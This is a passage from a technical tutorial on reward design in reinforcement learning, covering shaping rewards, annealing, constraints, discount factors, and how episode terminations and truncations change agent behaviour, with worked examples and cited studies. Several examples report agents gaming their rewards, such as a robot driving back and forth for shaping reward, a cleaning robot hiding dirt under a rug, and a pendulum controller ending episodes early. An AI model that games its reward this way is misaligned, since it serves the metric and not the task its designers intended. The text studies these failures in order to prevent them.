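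### Counting successes before training

A designer can run the starting policy before training and count how often it succeeds. If each episode succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average, and 3/p episodes give about a 95% chance of at least one success. If n episodes produce no successes, p could still be as high as about 3/n.

The agent usually needs more than one success to learn. Vasan and colleagues suggest at least ten arrivals per 20,000 steps, a rule of thumb based on their algorithm's settings. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains an arrival. Measuring the rate on the real robots took 13 to 33 minutes. The researchers chose time limits that put every robot above the threshold before training, so the robot experiments don't show what happens below it.

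For language models there is a more detailed rule. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the model should switch tools. The algorithm makes a group of N attempts at each problem and compares their rewards, so a group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability p, the expected number of useful groups among M is

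$$M\,[\,1 - (1 - p)^N\,]$$

Across 400 training runs, the model had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch after about 10 useful groups, an even chance after 35 and a nine-in-ten chance after 80. If p is 1%, the model needs about 236 groups of 16, or 3,800 attempts, for an even chance. With groups of 256, it needs only 38 groups but 9,700 attempts. The thresholds shifted with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, so other projects shouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

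The designer has to count how often the agent already produces the behaviour it needs to learn, which may be much rarer than success in general. The key works often enough that these models earned plenty of reward without ever switching. When switching was very rare in the pretraining data, all 90 runs failed to learn it, and training cut the model's already small chance of switching by between a quarter and a half. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly proves that, in a simple case where the wrong choice also earns reward half the time, training favours the right choice only if the model makes it often enough at the start.

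If the count is too low, more training and repeated problems are both worth trying before changing the reward. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, as the formula had predicted. Repeating problems helps because each repetition is a new group. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed the models 400 problems eight times each instead of once, all ten runs learned to switch, up from one in ten.

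The designer can also change the time limit. In experiments by Vasan and colleagues, one arm reached its target 7.8 times per 20,000 steps with a 30-second limit and 13 times with a six-second limit, probably because the shorter limit meant it spent less time stuck in unhelpful positions. Starting some episodes near the goal often helps more. On the 100-by-100 grid, an agent that starts a few cells from the goal will often find it by chance, so the reward can stay at −1 per step. The designer should still test the finished policy from the real starting positions.

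Easier versions of the task can help when the starting policy never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a language model to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found one, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Two methods that reward individual steps also failed, because they score a step by whether it improves the chance of success, and every score is zero when no attempt succeeds. When a stronger model supplied the scores, about half of the steps got non-zero values, but the first model still didn't learn.

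The model learned to solve the original task when an equal number of problems with five branches of length five were mixed in, with the same algorithm and a reward only for correct answers. The choice of easier problem mattered, because a model that practised on networks with two branches often checked only two branches of the harder ones. A model that practised on networks with five branches of length two learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.

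If none of these changes produces enough successes, the designer has a good reason to add a shaping reward. Adding one can also make sense when there are enough successes, because in some projects performance during training matters as well as the final policy. The brushing app learns while real patients are using it, so every unhelpful message it sends matters.

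## Keeping the task reward and the learning aids separate

Once a designer has decided to add a shaping reward, the simplest safeguard is to write it as a separate function. Knox recommends first writing a reward that states the task without any shaping, and only then adding a second function for guidance. In code, the arrangement takes three lines:

```
task  = task_reward(state, action, next_state)
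shape = shaping_reward(state, action, next_state)
train = task + w * shape
```

The learning algorithm receives only `train`. The program also logs the total task reward and the total shaping reward for each episode, before the algorithm clips or rescales anything. Every so often, it runs the current policy on test episodes with exploration switched off. The designer uses only task return to choose which policy to keep and to report how good it is.

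The split also makes clear what the designer may tune. Knox and colleagues object to adjusting a task specification until an algorithm does well on it. They accept trial and error for the shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution and changing it doesn't change the problem. They found no driving paper that separated the two.

### A training log with both returns

Suppose the parcel robot trains in a simulator with empty corridors, so that it can't collide with anything. Its task return is 60 for a delivery minus the minutes it spends outside the depot, and each episode lasts at most 60 minutes. At first the robot learns to stay in the depot, so the designer adds a shaping reward of 1 for each metre it moves towards the office, with w = 0.2. The office is 150 metres away, and the robot moves at 30 metres per minute. Training might then produce this (invented) log:

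| Training steps | Deliveries | Minutes out | Task return | Weighted shaping return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 60 | −57 | 22 | −35 |
| 500,000 | 60% | 38 | −2 | 34 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 22 | 35 | 33 | 68 |
| 1,500,000 | 95% | 31 | 26 | 60 | 86 |
| 2,000,000 | 90% | 49 | 5 | 114 | 119 |

For the first million steps, both returns rise and the shaping reward works as intended. After that, the training return keeps rising while the task return falls, because the robot has learned to drive back and forth before delivering. Each minute of this earns a reward of 3 for 15 metres of progress, minus a time penalty of 1. The delivery rate hardly changes, so a designer who watched only that and the training return would miss the problem.

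The designer should stop the run and go back to the policy saved at 1,000,000 steps. That policy should be tested on new episodes, because the best of several noisy scores is probably too high. The designer should then watch some recordings, find out which behaviour earns the extra shaping reward, and change the shaping function or its weight. Driving back and forth no longer increases the total reward when w is below 1/15, or about 0.067. Deducting the same amount for each metre away from the office also removes the gain. The task reward should stay as it is, since the log contains no evidence that it misstates the task.

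If both returns had fallen, the learning algorithm would be a more likely cause than the shaping. A small drop in task return may also be noise. More test episodes or a second run can show whether it is.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, logged two such scores for a simulated cleaning robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The robot trained on the reading of a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, while the true score counted pieces of dirt put in the bin. After 500 episodes, the sensor score was 23 out of a possible 24, and the true score was 0, having stayed near zero throughout training.

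Osei then subtracted 2 from the robot's reward each time it covered dirt, and 2 for still carrying dirt at the end. The sensor score was again 23, but now the robot put two of the four pieces in the bin. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because Osei also trained this robot for 300 more episodes and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of cleaning without the exploits. The penalties also require a complete list of the exploits. In this grid, the sensor's gain always equals the number of pieces binned plus the number of penalties, so a designer who can count the penalties could have calculated the true reward instead.

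### Phasing the shaping out

The most direct way to limit the harm of shaping is *annealing*, which means reducing w to zero during training. The agent gets help while it needs it and then trains on the task reward alone.

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value, which fits the same arrangement. The parcel robot's task reward keeps its full penalty of 20,000, and the shaping reward adds back 20,000 for each collision. With w = 0.99, the effective penalty is 200. Suppose the robot's early policy delivers in 30 minutes but collides on one trip in ten. At the full penalty, a trip has an expected return of 60 − 30 − 2,000 = −1,970, so staying in the depot is far better. At a penalty of 200, the expected return is 60 − 30 − 20 = 10, so the robot has a reason to go out and practise.

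The same arithmetic limits how fast the designer can withdraw the refund. At one collision in ten trips, driving beats staying in the depot only while the effective penalty is below 300. At one in a hundred, the limit is 3,000. Once the robot delivers in 20 minutes and collides once in a thousand trips, the limit is 40,000, and the designer can safely apply the full penalty of 20,000. A schedule tied to the measured collision rate therefore seems safer than one tied to the number of training steps.

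While w is changing, the training return changes even if the policy doesn't, so only the task return allows a fair comparison between early and late policies. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises evaluating against the final task metric throughout training. It also warns that abrupt changes can leave the agent fitting its value estimates to a moving target or its policy to an intermediate goal.

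Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested introducing penalties gradually on simulated robots. They first trained each robot only on rewards for doing the task. When progress levelled off, they added terms for qualities such as smooth movement and low effort, and raised their weight to a target value. On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, the success rate was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% for robots trained on the full reward from the start. For a mobile robot, it was 65.8% compared with 52.4%. At a weight of 0.75, both methods almost always failed on the arm tasks.

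Switching after 250,000 steps was too early, but the exact timing mattered little after that, and an instant change did nearly as well as a gradual one. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this is because the first reward is part of the second. A sudden change may be harder for an agent that loses a shaping reward it has relied on. They also mention that a three-stage version of the idea was largely ineffective in an earlier project on driving trucks.

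Keeping the rewards apart had a practical purpose. Their algorithms learn from a store of past steps, and the program saved the two rewards for each step separately, so when the weight changed, it could recalculate the training reward for old steps and keep using them.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The discounted terms cancel between consecutive steps, so the agent can't gain by going round in circles.

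The function Φ is called a potential, and a typical choice is the negative of the distance to the goal. The guarantee covers the optimal policy, which an algorithm may not find in the time available. Knox notes that people often overlook the proof's assumptions. One is that the agent stores a separate value for each state, which a neural network doesn't do. Knox also cites a proof that this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the agent better initial value estimates, which is essentially the help that Sutton and Barto recommend.

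Some designers anneal potential-based terms as well. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on a learning system for chip design, multiplies the term by a weight that follows a cosine curve down to zero. A standard cosine schedule keeps 85% of the starting weight after a quarter of the period, 50% at halfway and 15% at three quarters. The guarantee holds at any weight, but in a training run of limited length, a strong term can steer the agent towards states that have high potential but don't help with the task.

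### Limits in place of weights

Designers often add penalties for things they want to keep within a limit, such as how far a robot tilts. They then have to guess what weight will produce the right amount of tilting. A *constraint* states the limit directly, and the training program finds the weight. If g is the measured amount of tilting and ε the limit, a common method repeatedly updates the weight λ by

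$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g - \varepsilon))$$

where η is a step size. The weight grows while the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks when it has room to spare. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this idea to behaviour that either happens or doesn't at each step, so the designer only has to say how often it should happen.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared fixed penalties with constraints on a problem outside reinforcement learning. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried produced an average of 70%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the constraint method, 15 did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They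 acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) used no task reward in *Constraints as Rewards*. They wanted a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from any pose, and their constraints required it to end in the right pose, with its body level, without falling, hitting the floor or swinging its legs too fast. In simulation, none of five hand-designed rewards got the robot upright, but two of the constraints were enough. The policy trained with all five constraints then worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses tested. Five rewards is a small sample, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward would work. They also say the method may not suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible, which have no natural limit to use as a constraint.

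An agent trained with constraint methods can still break the limits while it is learning. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) therefore shift weight from the main reward to the penalties as a robot approaches a limit. With a single limit, the main reward's weight is 1 minus the square of the fraction of the limit used. It is 0.75 at half the limit, 0.19 at nine tenths and 0 at the limit.

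A simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained this way almost never exceeded its tilt limits. It also earned up to 50% more of the main reward, which was for forward speed, than it did with comparable methods. A real one learned to walk within an hour without falling. In simulation, a fixed penalty also kept the robot within its limits almost all the time, but only after a search for a good penalty weight.

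Replacing a penalty with a constraint can change the task. Earlier, the parcel robot's owner weighed collisions against minutes and preferred the slow delivery (25 minutes, one collision in 2,000 trips) to the normal one (20 minutes, one in 1,000). If the owner instead set a limit of one collision in 1,000 trips, both would meet it, and the normal delivery would win because the robot would get no credit for being safer than the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for preferences. Freitag and colleagues make a similar point about energy use and smoothness, which people usually want to improve without a particular threshold in mind. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise concludes that no one method suits every application.

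### Using the heuristic only while the task return holds up

A designer can also put the constraint on the task return itself. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies side by side. One learns only from the heuristic reward, meaning the dense reward that the designer wrote to help the agent. The other learns from

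$$(1 + \alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{heuristic}}$$

and must do at least as well on the task as the first. When it falls behind, α rises and the task reward counts for more. When it is ahead, α falls towards zero. The two policies share their data, so the method needs no more simulated experience than ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues tested the method, called HEPO, on 29 simulated robot tasks with heuristic rewards that experts had carefully tuned. A policy trained with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic alone. Training on a fixed-weight sum of the task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse than training on the heuristic alone, possibly because no single weight suits all the tasks. Separating the task reward from the heuristic therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, and the designer still has to choose w well.

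HEPO's advantage was larger with worse rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result with the experts' reward, HEPO scored 0.94, while training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44.

Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 in the same test, and on the 29 tasks it had done no better than the task reward alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers used each heuristic reward as the potential Φ, which should estimate how promising a state is, although its designer had written it to reward single steps. Still, the result shows that designers can't expect good performance from using just any reward as the potential.

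HEPO has to train two policies, and Lee and colleagues offer no proof that it finds an optimal policy. The constraint only requires the policy to perform as well as one trained on the heuristic. If the heuristic is useless, a policy can meet this constraint and perform badly, so the designer still needs to check the task return.

### Two discount factors

A designer can also change what the agent optimizes by lowering the discount factor, without changing either reward function. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists this and adding a shaping reward as the two main ways to train on something other than the real objective. Knox therefore keeps two discount factors. One is part of the task and is used to calculate the return when judging a policy. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm. It is no higher than the first, and usually at most 0.99 when the agent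 uses a neural network. A lower value tends to make learning more stable but moves the algorithm's objective further from the task.

When the task's discount factor is 1, as it is for the parcel robot, the designer can tune the algorithm's discount factor like any other setting, choosing the value that gives the best task return.

To see how far ahead an algorithm effectively looks, one can calculate when a reward falls to a tenth of its value. This takes ln 0.1 / ln γ steps. Knox does the calculation for a car that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds:

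| Algorithm's discount factor | Steps until a reward keeps 10% of its value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21.9 | 2.19 seconds |
| 0.99 | 229 | 22.9 seconds |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 230 seconds |

With γ = 0.99, an event one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its value, so the car has almost no reason to avoid a traffic jam it will reach in a minute. With γ = 0.999, the event counts for 55% of its value.

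How much time a discount factor covers depends on the length of a step. If the same car chose an action every 0.05 seconds, γ = 0.99 would cover only half as much time. To cover the same time as before, the designer would have to raise γ to √0.99, or about 0.995.

### Objections to keeping them apart

A designer who doesn't know the true reward still has to judge the trained policy, and can use whatever measure they judge it by as a provisional task reward. Shi and Knox offer a way to derive such a reward from a description in ordinary language. If two versions of the task both seem plausible, the program can log a return for each, so the designer can check whether the two returns rank the trained policies differently.

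A second function also takes more work, mostly in deciding what counts as success, but the designer needs to decide that anyway to evaluate the result. Logging another number at each step adds almost no work. Some task metrics, such as passengers' ratings of a ride, take a lot of effort to collect, so the designer may be able to measure them only for a few saved policies.

The best objection to removing the shaping is that leaving it in place may do no harm. On the grid, a bonus below 2 never changed the best route. In one short training phase for *PhysEDA*, annealing a related guidance term was no better than keeping a small constant weight. A designer can test this by setting w to zero and training the already trained policy a little longer. If the task return doesn't improve, the designer has little reason to remove the shaping, though a short test may miss a better policy very different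 from the current one.

Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. Without a separate task return, the designer may never notice this harm. Knox and colleagues cite a racing-game project whose reward favoured the centre of the track. Its researchers acknowledged that the cars didn't take the best lines, partly because they kept trying to return to the centre.

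### What a paper should report

Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step, and to explain why they chose them. Only one of the ten driving papers they studied most closely described all four thoroughly. For a project that uses shaping, a fuller list would be:

- the task metric, and the task reward with the reasons for its weights
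- the shaping reward, its weight and any schedule, and how many versions the researchers tried
- any constraints, with the limits set and the levels the final policy reached
- the discount factors of the task and the algorithm, and the length of a step
- the conditions that end an episode, including any time limit
- the task return and the training return over the course of training, for every run
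- the rule for choosing the final policy, and its task return on new test episodes

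## Choosing when an episode ends

The rule that ends an episode can change an agent's behaviour as much as any term in the reward. The agent receives no reward after the end. The standard mathematics represents this as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward at every step. An agent that maximizes return therefore compares zero with the return it expects from continuing. It learns to end the episode early if continuing would bring mostly penalties, and to delay the end if continuing would bring mostly rewards.

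### When an early end pays

Suppose a simulated walking robot gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal 200 steps away, and a fall also ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal has a return of −200, while falling over after 10 steps has a return of −10. With γ = 0.99, the returns are −87 and −9.6. Ending the episode at the fall spares the robot 190 more steps at −1 each, though the designer may have meant it as a punishment.

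A reward at the goal discourages an agent from ending the episode early only if the agent is likely to reach the goal. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot drops the collision penalty and ends the episode at a collision instead. A trained robot that delivers in 20 minutes would lose a return of 40 by colliding at the start. But an untrained robot that wanders for an hour and delivers one time in twenty has an expected return of 3 − 60 = −57. Once it is in the corridor, it can avoid nearly all of that loss by colliding immediately, so it may learn to crash before it learns to deliver.

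*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots this trap for a motor that has to balance a pendulum upright. The cost at each step was the squared angle from upright plus the squared torque. The policy had a single parameter θ, the ratio of torque to angle, so one curve shows how well every policy performs. The best θ was about −0.1, but the curve also had a false optimum near 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down.

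The researchers then ended each episode when the pendulum tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). This created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over to stop the negative rewards. The false optima disappeared when they combined the same rule with a bonus for every step before the end, or replaced the negative rewards with rewards that are never negative. They also recommend a penalty at the end, and think earlier papers had not stressed the danger enough.

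The right size for such a penalty depends on what the agent avoids by ending the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step forever adds up to −100. If the walking robot gets −100 on the step when it falls, falling is exactly as bad as never arriving, and any walk that reaches the goal is better.

### When putting off the end pays

Many simulated walking tasks give the robot a *survival bonus* for every step on which it stays upright. The next section lists the amounts in standard benchmarks. Adding a constant to every reward changes the ranking of policies when the agent can affect the length of an episode, but not when all episodes have the same length or never end.

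With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose walking earns 1 more per step, but the robot is still clumsy and has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With a bonus of b, the robot's expected return from walking is (b + 1)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

| Survival bonus | Standing still | Walking, with a 1% chance of a fall per step |
|---|---|---|
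| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 5 | 500 | 302 |

With a bonus of 5, walking gives more reward than standing still only if the robot falls less often than about once every 500 steps. The robot is unlikely to learn to walk that well while standing still gives more reward.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried these three bonuses on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten training runs for each. They tested every policy without the bonus, which made the comparison fair. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, did far better than the others. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, as expected from the table. With no bonus, it fell forward, even though walking scores higher than falling in the table. A fall produces some forward speed at once, which made walking hard to learn, and the agent never discovered a basic gait.

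Even a survival bonus of 1 can be too large. When Reda and colleagues had the policy choose target angles for the joints instead of torques, the walker easily found a fixed set of angles that kept it standing and tended to get stuck there. They avoided this by first training it from a wider range of starting poses. In most walking tasks, a survival bonus is a shaping reward, so it belongs in the separate shaping function and not in the task return.

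### Cutting hopeless episodes short

Ending an episode early also changes the data the agent learns from. If a character has fallen and can't get up, the rest of the episode only fills that data with struggling on the floor. Researchers who trained a simulated humanoid to imitate motion-capture recordings ended each episode as soon as its torso or head touched the ground. All the rewards were positive, so a humanoid that fell missed out on the reward it could have collected in the rest of the 20-second episode.

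The scores below are returns on a scale from 0 to 1. During testing, the researchers let every episode run its full length.

| Skill | With early ends | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Spin kick | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When episodes didn't end early, the humanoid could fall over and mime the movements while lying on the ground. Ending episodes early hardly helped with walking, presumably because walking is easy enough to learn without it. Most of these scores come from a single training run, but the gaps for the three acrobatic skills are large. Hämäläinen and colleagues similarly found that, for another simulated humanoid, ending episodes as soon as any part other than the feet touched the ground made the optimization landscape smoother.

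A designer can use the same method to enforce a constraint. Sun, Xu and colleagues end the episode whenever the agent breaks a limit in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021). They prove that the best policy is the same as in the constrained task, as long as the reward for ending this way is low enough. In small deterministic worlds where the agent can't leave the forbidden states after entering them, ending early also reduces the exploration needed in the worst case. With 100 states, 40 of them forbidden, it falls by a factor of at least 100/61, or about 1.6.

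The disadvantage is that the agent explores less of its environment. In a maze with lava, a random agent whose episodes ended at the lava explored a much smaller area than one that could cross it. Sun and colleagues call this the main difficulty for standard algorithms and changed the learning algorithm to address it. Their method is also stricter than some constraints require. If a task allows three violations per episode, ending at the first one may rule out good policies, or even every policy that completes the task.

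### Survival bias in learned rewards

A designer who learns the reward from demonstrations may not notice whether it is positive or negative. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method, a classifier estimates the probability D that a given step came from an expert, and the agent earns more for steps that look expert. Of the two common formulas for the reward, −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the resulting problems *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

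Survival bias is the same problem that the reward for progress caused on the grid. Even if a perfect classifier rewards only expert moves, an agent can alternate between wrong and right moves just before the goal. When γ is above about 0.62, this again gives a higher return than finishing.

The negative reward can make an agent look competent when it has learned nothing from the expert. In two simple gridworlds where only the goal ended the episode, agents learned to reach it even when the researchers fixed D at 0.5, which removed all information about the demonstrations. The negative reward led to worse policies in other gridworlds, where opening the wrong door or touching lava could also end the episode. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and did better in these harder gridworlds. They averaged their results over only three runs.

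*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a quick test for both biases. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to keep alternating in the +1 version and end the episode in the −1 version. Of the three GAIL implementations tested, two matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random in the −1 version, and the third had the opposite bias. Reward designers can run both versions on their own training code before using it on an expensive task.

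### Time limits that are not part of the task

The episodes discussed so far end because of something that happens in the task, but many training episodes stop only because a time limit runs out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses *termination* for an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, such as a fall or an arrival, and *truncation* for a cutoff after which the episode could have continued.

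The difference matters because most algorithms learn values by *bootstrapping*, which means using one estimate to improve another. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its value estimate for the previous state towards a target y:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation} \end{cases}$$

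Here v̂(s′) is the current estimate of the value of s′. The second term disappears after a termination, because no more reward can follow, but it must stay after a truncation, because the agent could have gone on earning reward.

The error can be large for the robot that stands still to collect a bonus of 1 per step. Its state is always worth 100. Ten steps before a cutoff, the rewards left in the episode add up to (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01, or about 9.6. The discounted value of the last state adds 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90.4, for a total of 100. A program that treats the cutoff as a true end leaves out the 90.4 and values the state at 9.6.

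If the agent can't see how much time is left, it averages these values over the whole episode. Standing still then appears to be worth 90 with a limit of 1,000 steps, but only 57 with a limit of 200. When the reward is −1 per step, the error goes the other way, and an agent that makes no progress appears to lose much less than it really does.

OpenAI Gym, for years the usual interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, did not clearly separate the two kinds of end. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them as separate signals:

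```
next_state, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
target = reward + gamma * value(next_state) * (not terminated)
```

The training program starts a new episode when either `terminated` or `truncated` is true, but only `terminated` removes the value of the next state from the learning target. When only `truncated` is true, that value must come from the last state of the old episode, not the first state of the new one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two signals the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

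Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) named the correction *partial-episode bootstrapping* in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and tested it with PPO. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in 300-step episodes, then tested them for up to a million steps. The corrected agents did significantly better than the standard ones. Even when trained in episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. It trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

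The correction also helped agents that learn from stored experience. As an agent improves, it runs out of time in different places, so old steps that treat a timeout as a true end become misleading. In a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, a standard agent learned much more slowly when it stored more past steps. With the correction, it learned faster, and the amount stored made almost no difference. Reda and colleagues found that the correction also significantly improved a different algorithm, TD3, especially on a simulated ant and half-cheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

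Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents often do well without the correction, for example when the time limit is so long that they rarely reach it. Bootstrapping also depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. If every episode starts in the same place, the agent may see certain states only just before the cutoff and never learn what follows them. Starting some episodes in other places helps with this.

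Methods that use complete returns instead of bootstrapping can let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode until the missing rewards, after discounting, are too small to matter. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, then 459 extra steps keep the error in the return below 1 for every step within the original limit.

### Deadlines that are part of the task

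Sometimes a time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a fixed playing time. The cutoff is then a termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time is left, because the best action depends on it. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't observe the time left can do no better than never jumping.

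They compared all three treatments in a gridworld with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and episodes lasted three steps. The agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three steps. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a time limit. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, which is not the best policy for either task.

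Handling the time limit correctly for the wrong task can also produce behavior that looks like a fault. A hopper that could observe the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode. This covers the most distance in 300 steps, but it is a bad strategy if the task is to keep hopping. Towers and colleagues make the same point about a car race. If the last lap ends in a termination, it doesn't matter that the car would crash just after the line, but if it ends in a truncation, the car should drive as though the race continued.

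### Other cutoffs

Some truncations come from events other than a time limit. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy while an expert watches and presses an emergency stop when necessary. Recording each stop as a termination made the policy put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward added for fine-tuning was always zero, because a stop cut off all the other reward the policy could still receive. The method therefore records each stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the next state keeps its value. The designer can then penalize needing help with an explicit term and choose its weight.

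Language models have a similar problem when a training program cuts off long responses. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the program marks it wrong, which adds a length penalty that nobody wrote into the reward. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the expected reward is then the chance of finishing times the accuracy of finished responses. A model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right scores 0.30, but it can score 0.36 by finishing 80% and getting only 45% of those right. In Skywork's training, the limit initially cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, the model improved mainly by finishing more often, while the accuracy of its finished responses fell sharply. *DAPO* (2025) reports that leaving cut-off responses out of the training updates raised a model's score on a mathematics competition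 from 30% to 36%. But the Skywork team found that leaving them out made no difference to accuracy once the model had room to finish, and kept penalizing them because that made responses shorter. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training methods, found that leaving them out helped substantially with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but helped little for long reasoning with a limit of 20,000. DAPO's final version includes an explicit penalty, which a designer can see and adjust, that rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

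### A procedure for the designer

1. List everything that can stop an episode, including time limits and people who step in. For each one, decide whether the real task would also be over.
2. If it would, record a termination. Add a final reward or penalty for any real consequences that the agent would otherwise escape.
3. If the cause is a real deadline, also give the agent the remaining time as an input.
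4. If the task could have continued, record a truncation and keep the value of the last state in the target.
5. Before training, calculate the return for ending the episode at the first opportunity and for doing nothing as long as possible. Both should be lower than the return for a competent policy. If either is higher than an early, clumsy policy can expect, the agent may get stuck there.
6. After training, count how often each kind of end occurs, and run some tests well past the training limit if the task has no deadline.

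For the parcel robot, the first four steps might give this list:

| Event | Record as | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers the parcel and returns | Termination | Nothing, as the task reward covers it |
| Robot tips over and waits 30 minutes for help | Termination | A penalty of 30 for the lost time |
| Building closes and staff collect the robot | Termination | Time until closing, as an input |
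| Simulator reaches its 60-minute limit | Truncation | Value of the last state |
| Engineer stops the robot to adjust a camera | Truncation | Value of the last state |

A collision is harder to classify. After a light bump the real robot could carry on, so the episode should continue after the penalty of 20,000. Ending the episode there would save training time, and with a penalty that large the robot would have no reason to seek collisions, but it would never practise what to do after one.

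## Reading the rewards that standard benchmarks supply

Researchers who compare learning algorithms usually take their reward functions from a benchmark, a set of simulated tasks that come with rewards, and report the return their agents earn. These rewards mix terms that state the task with terms that help the agent learn it, so an agent can earn a high return without doing the task well.

### The walking robots in Gymnasium

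Gymnasium includes a set of robot tasks that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the organization that maintains them estimates that hundreds or even thousands of papers have used them. One of the best known is Humanoid, a simulated person with 17 motors. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The reward at each step is

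$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - 0.0000005\,\lVert F \rVert^2$$

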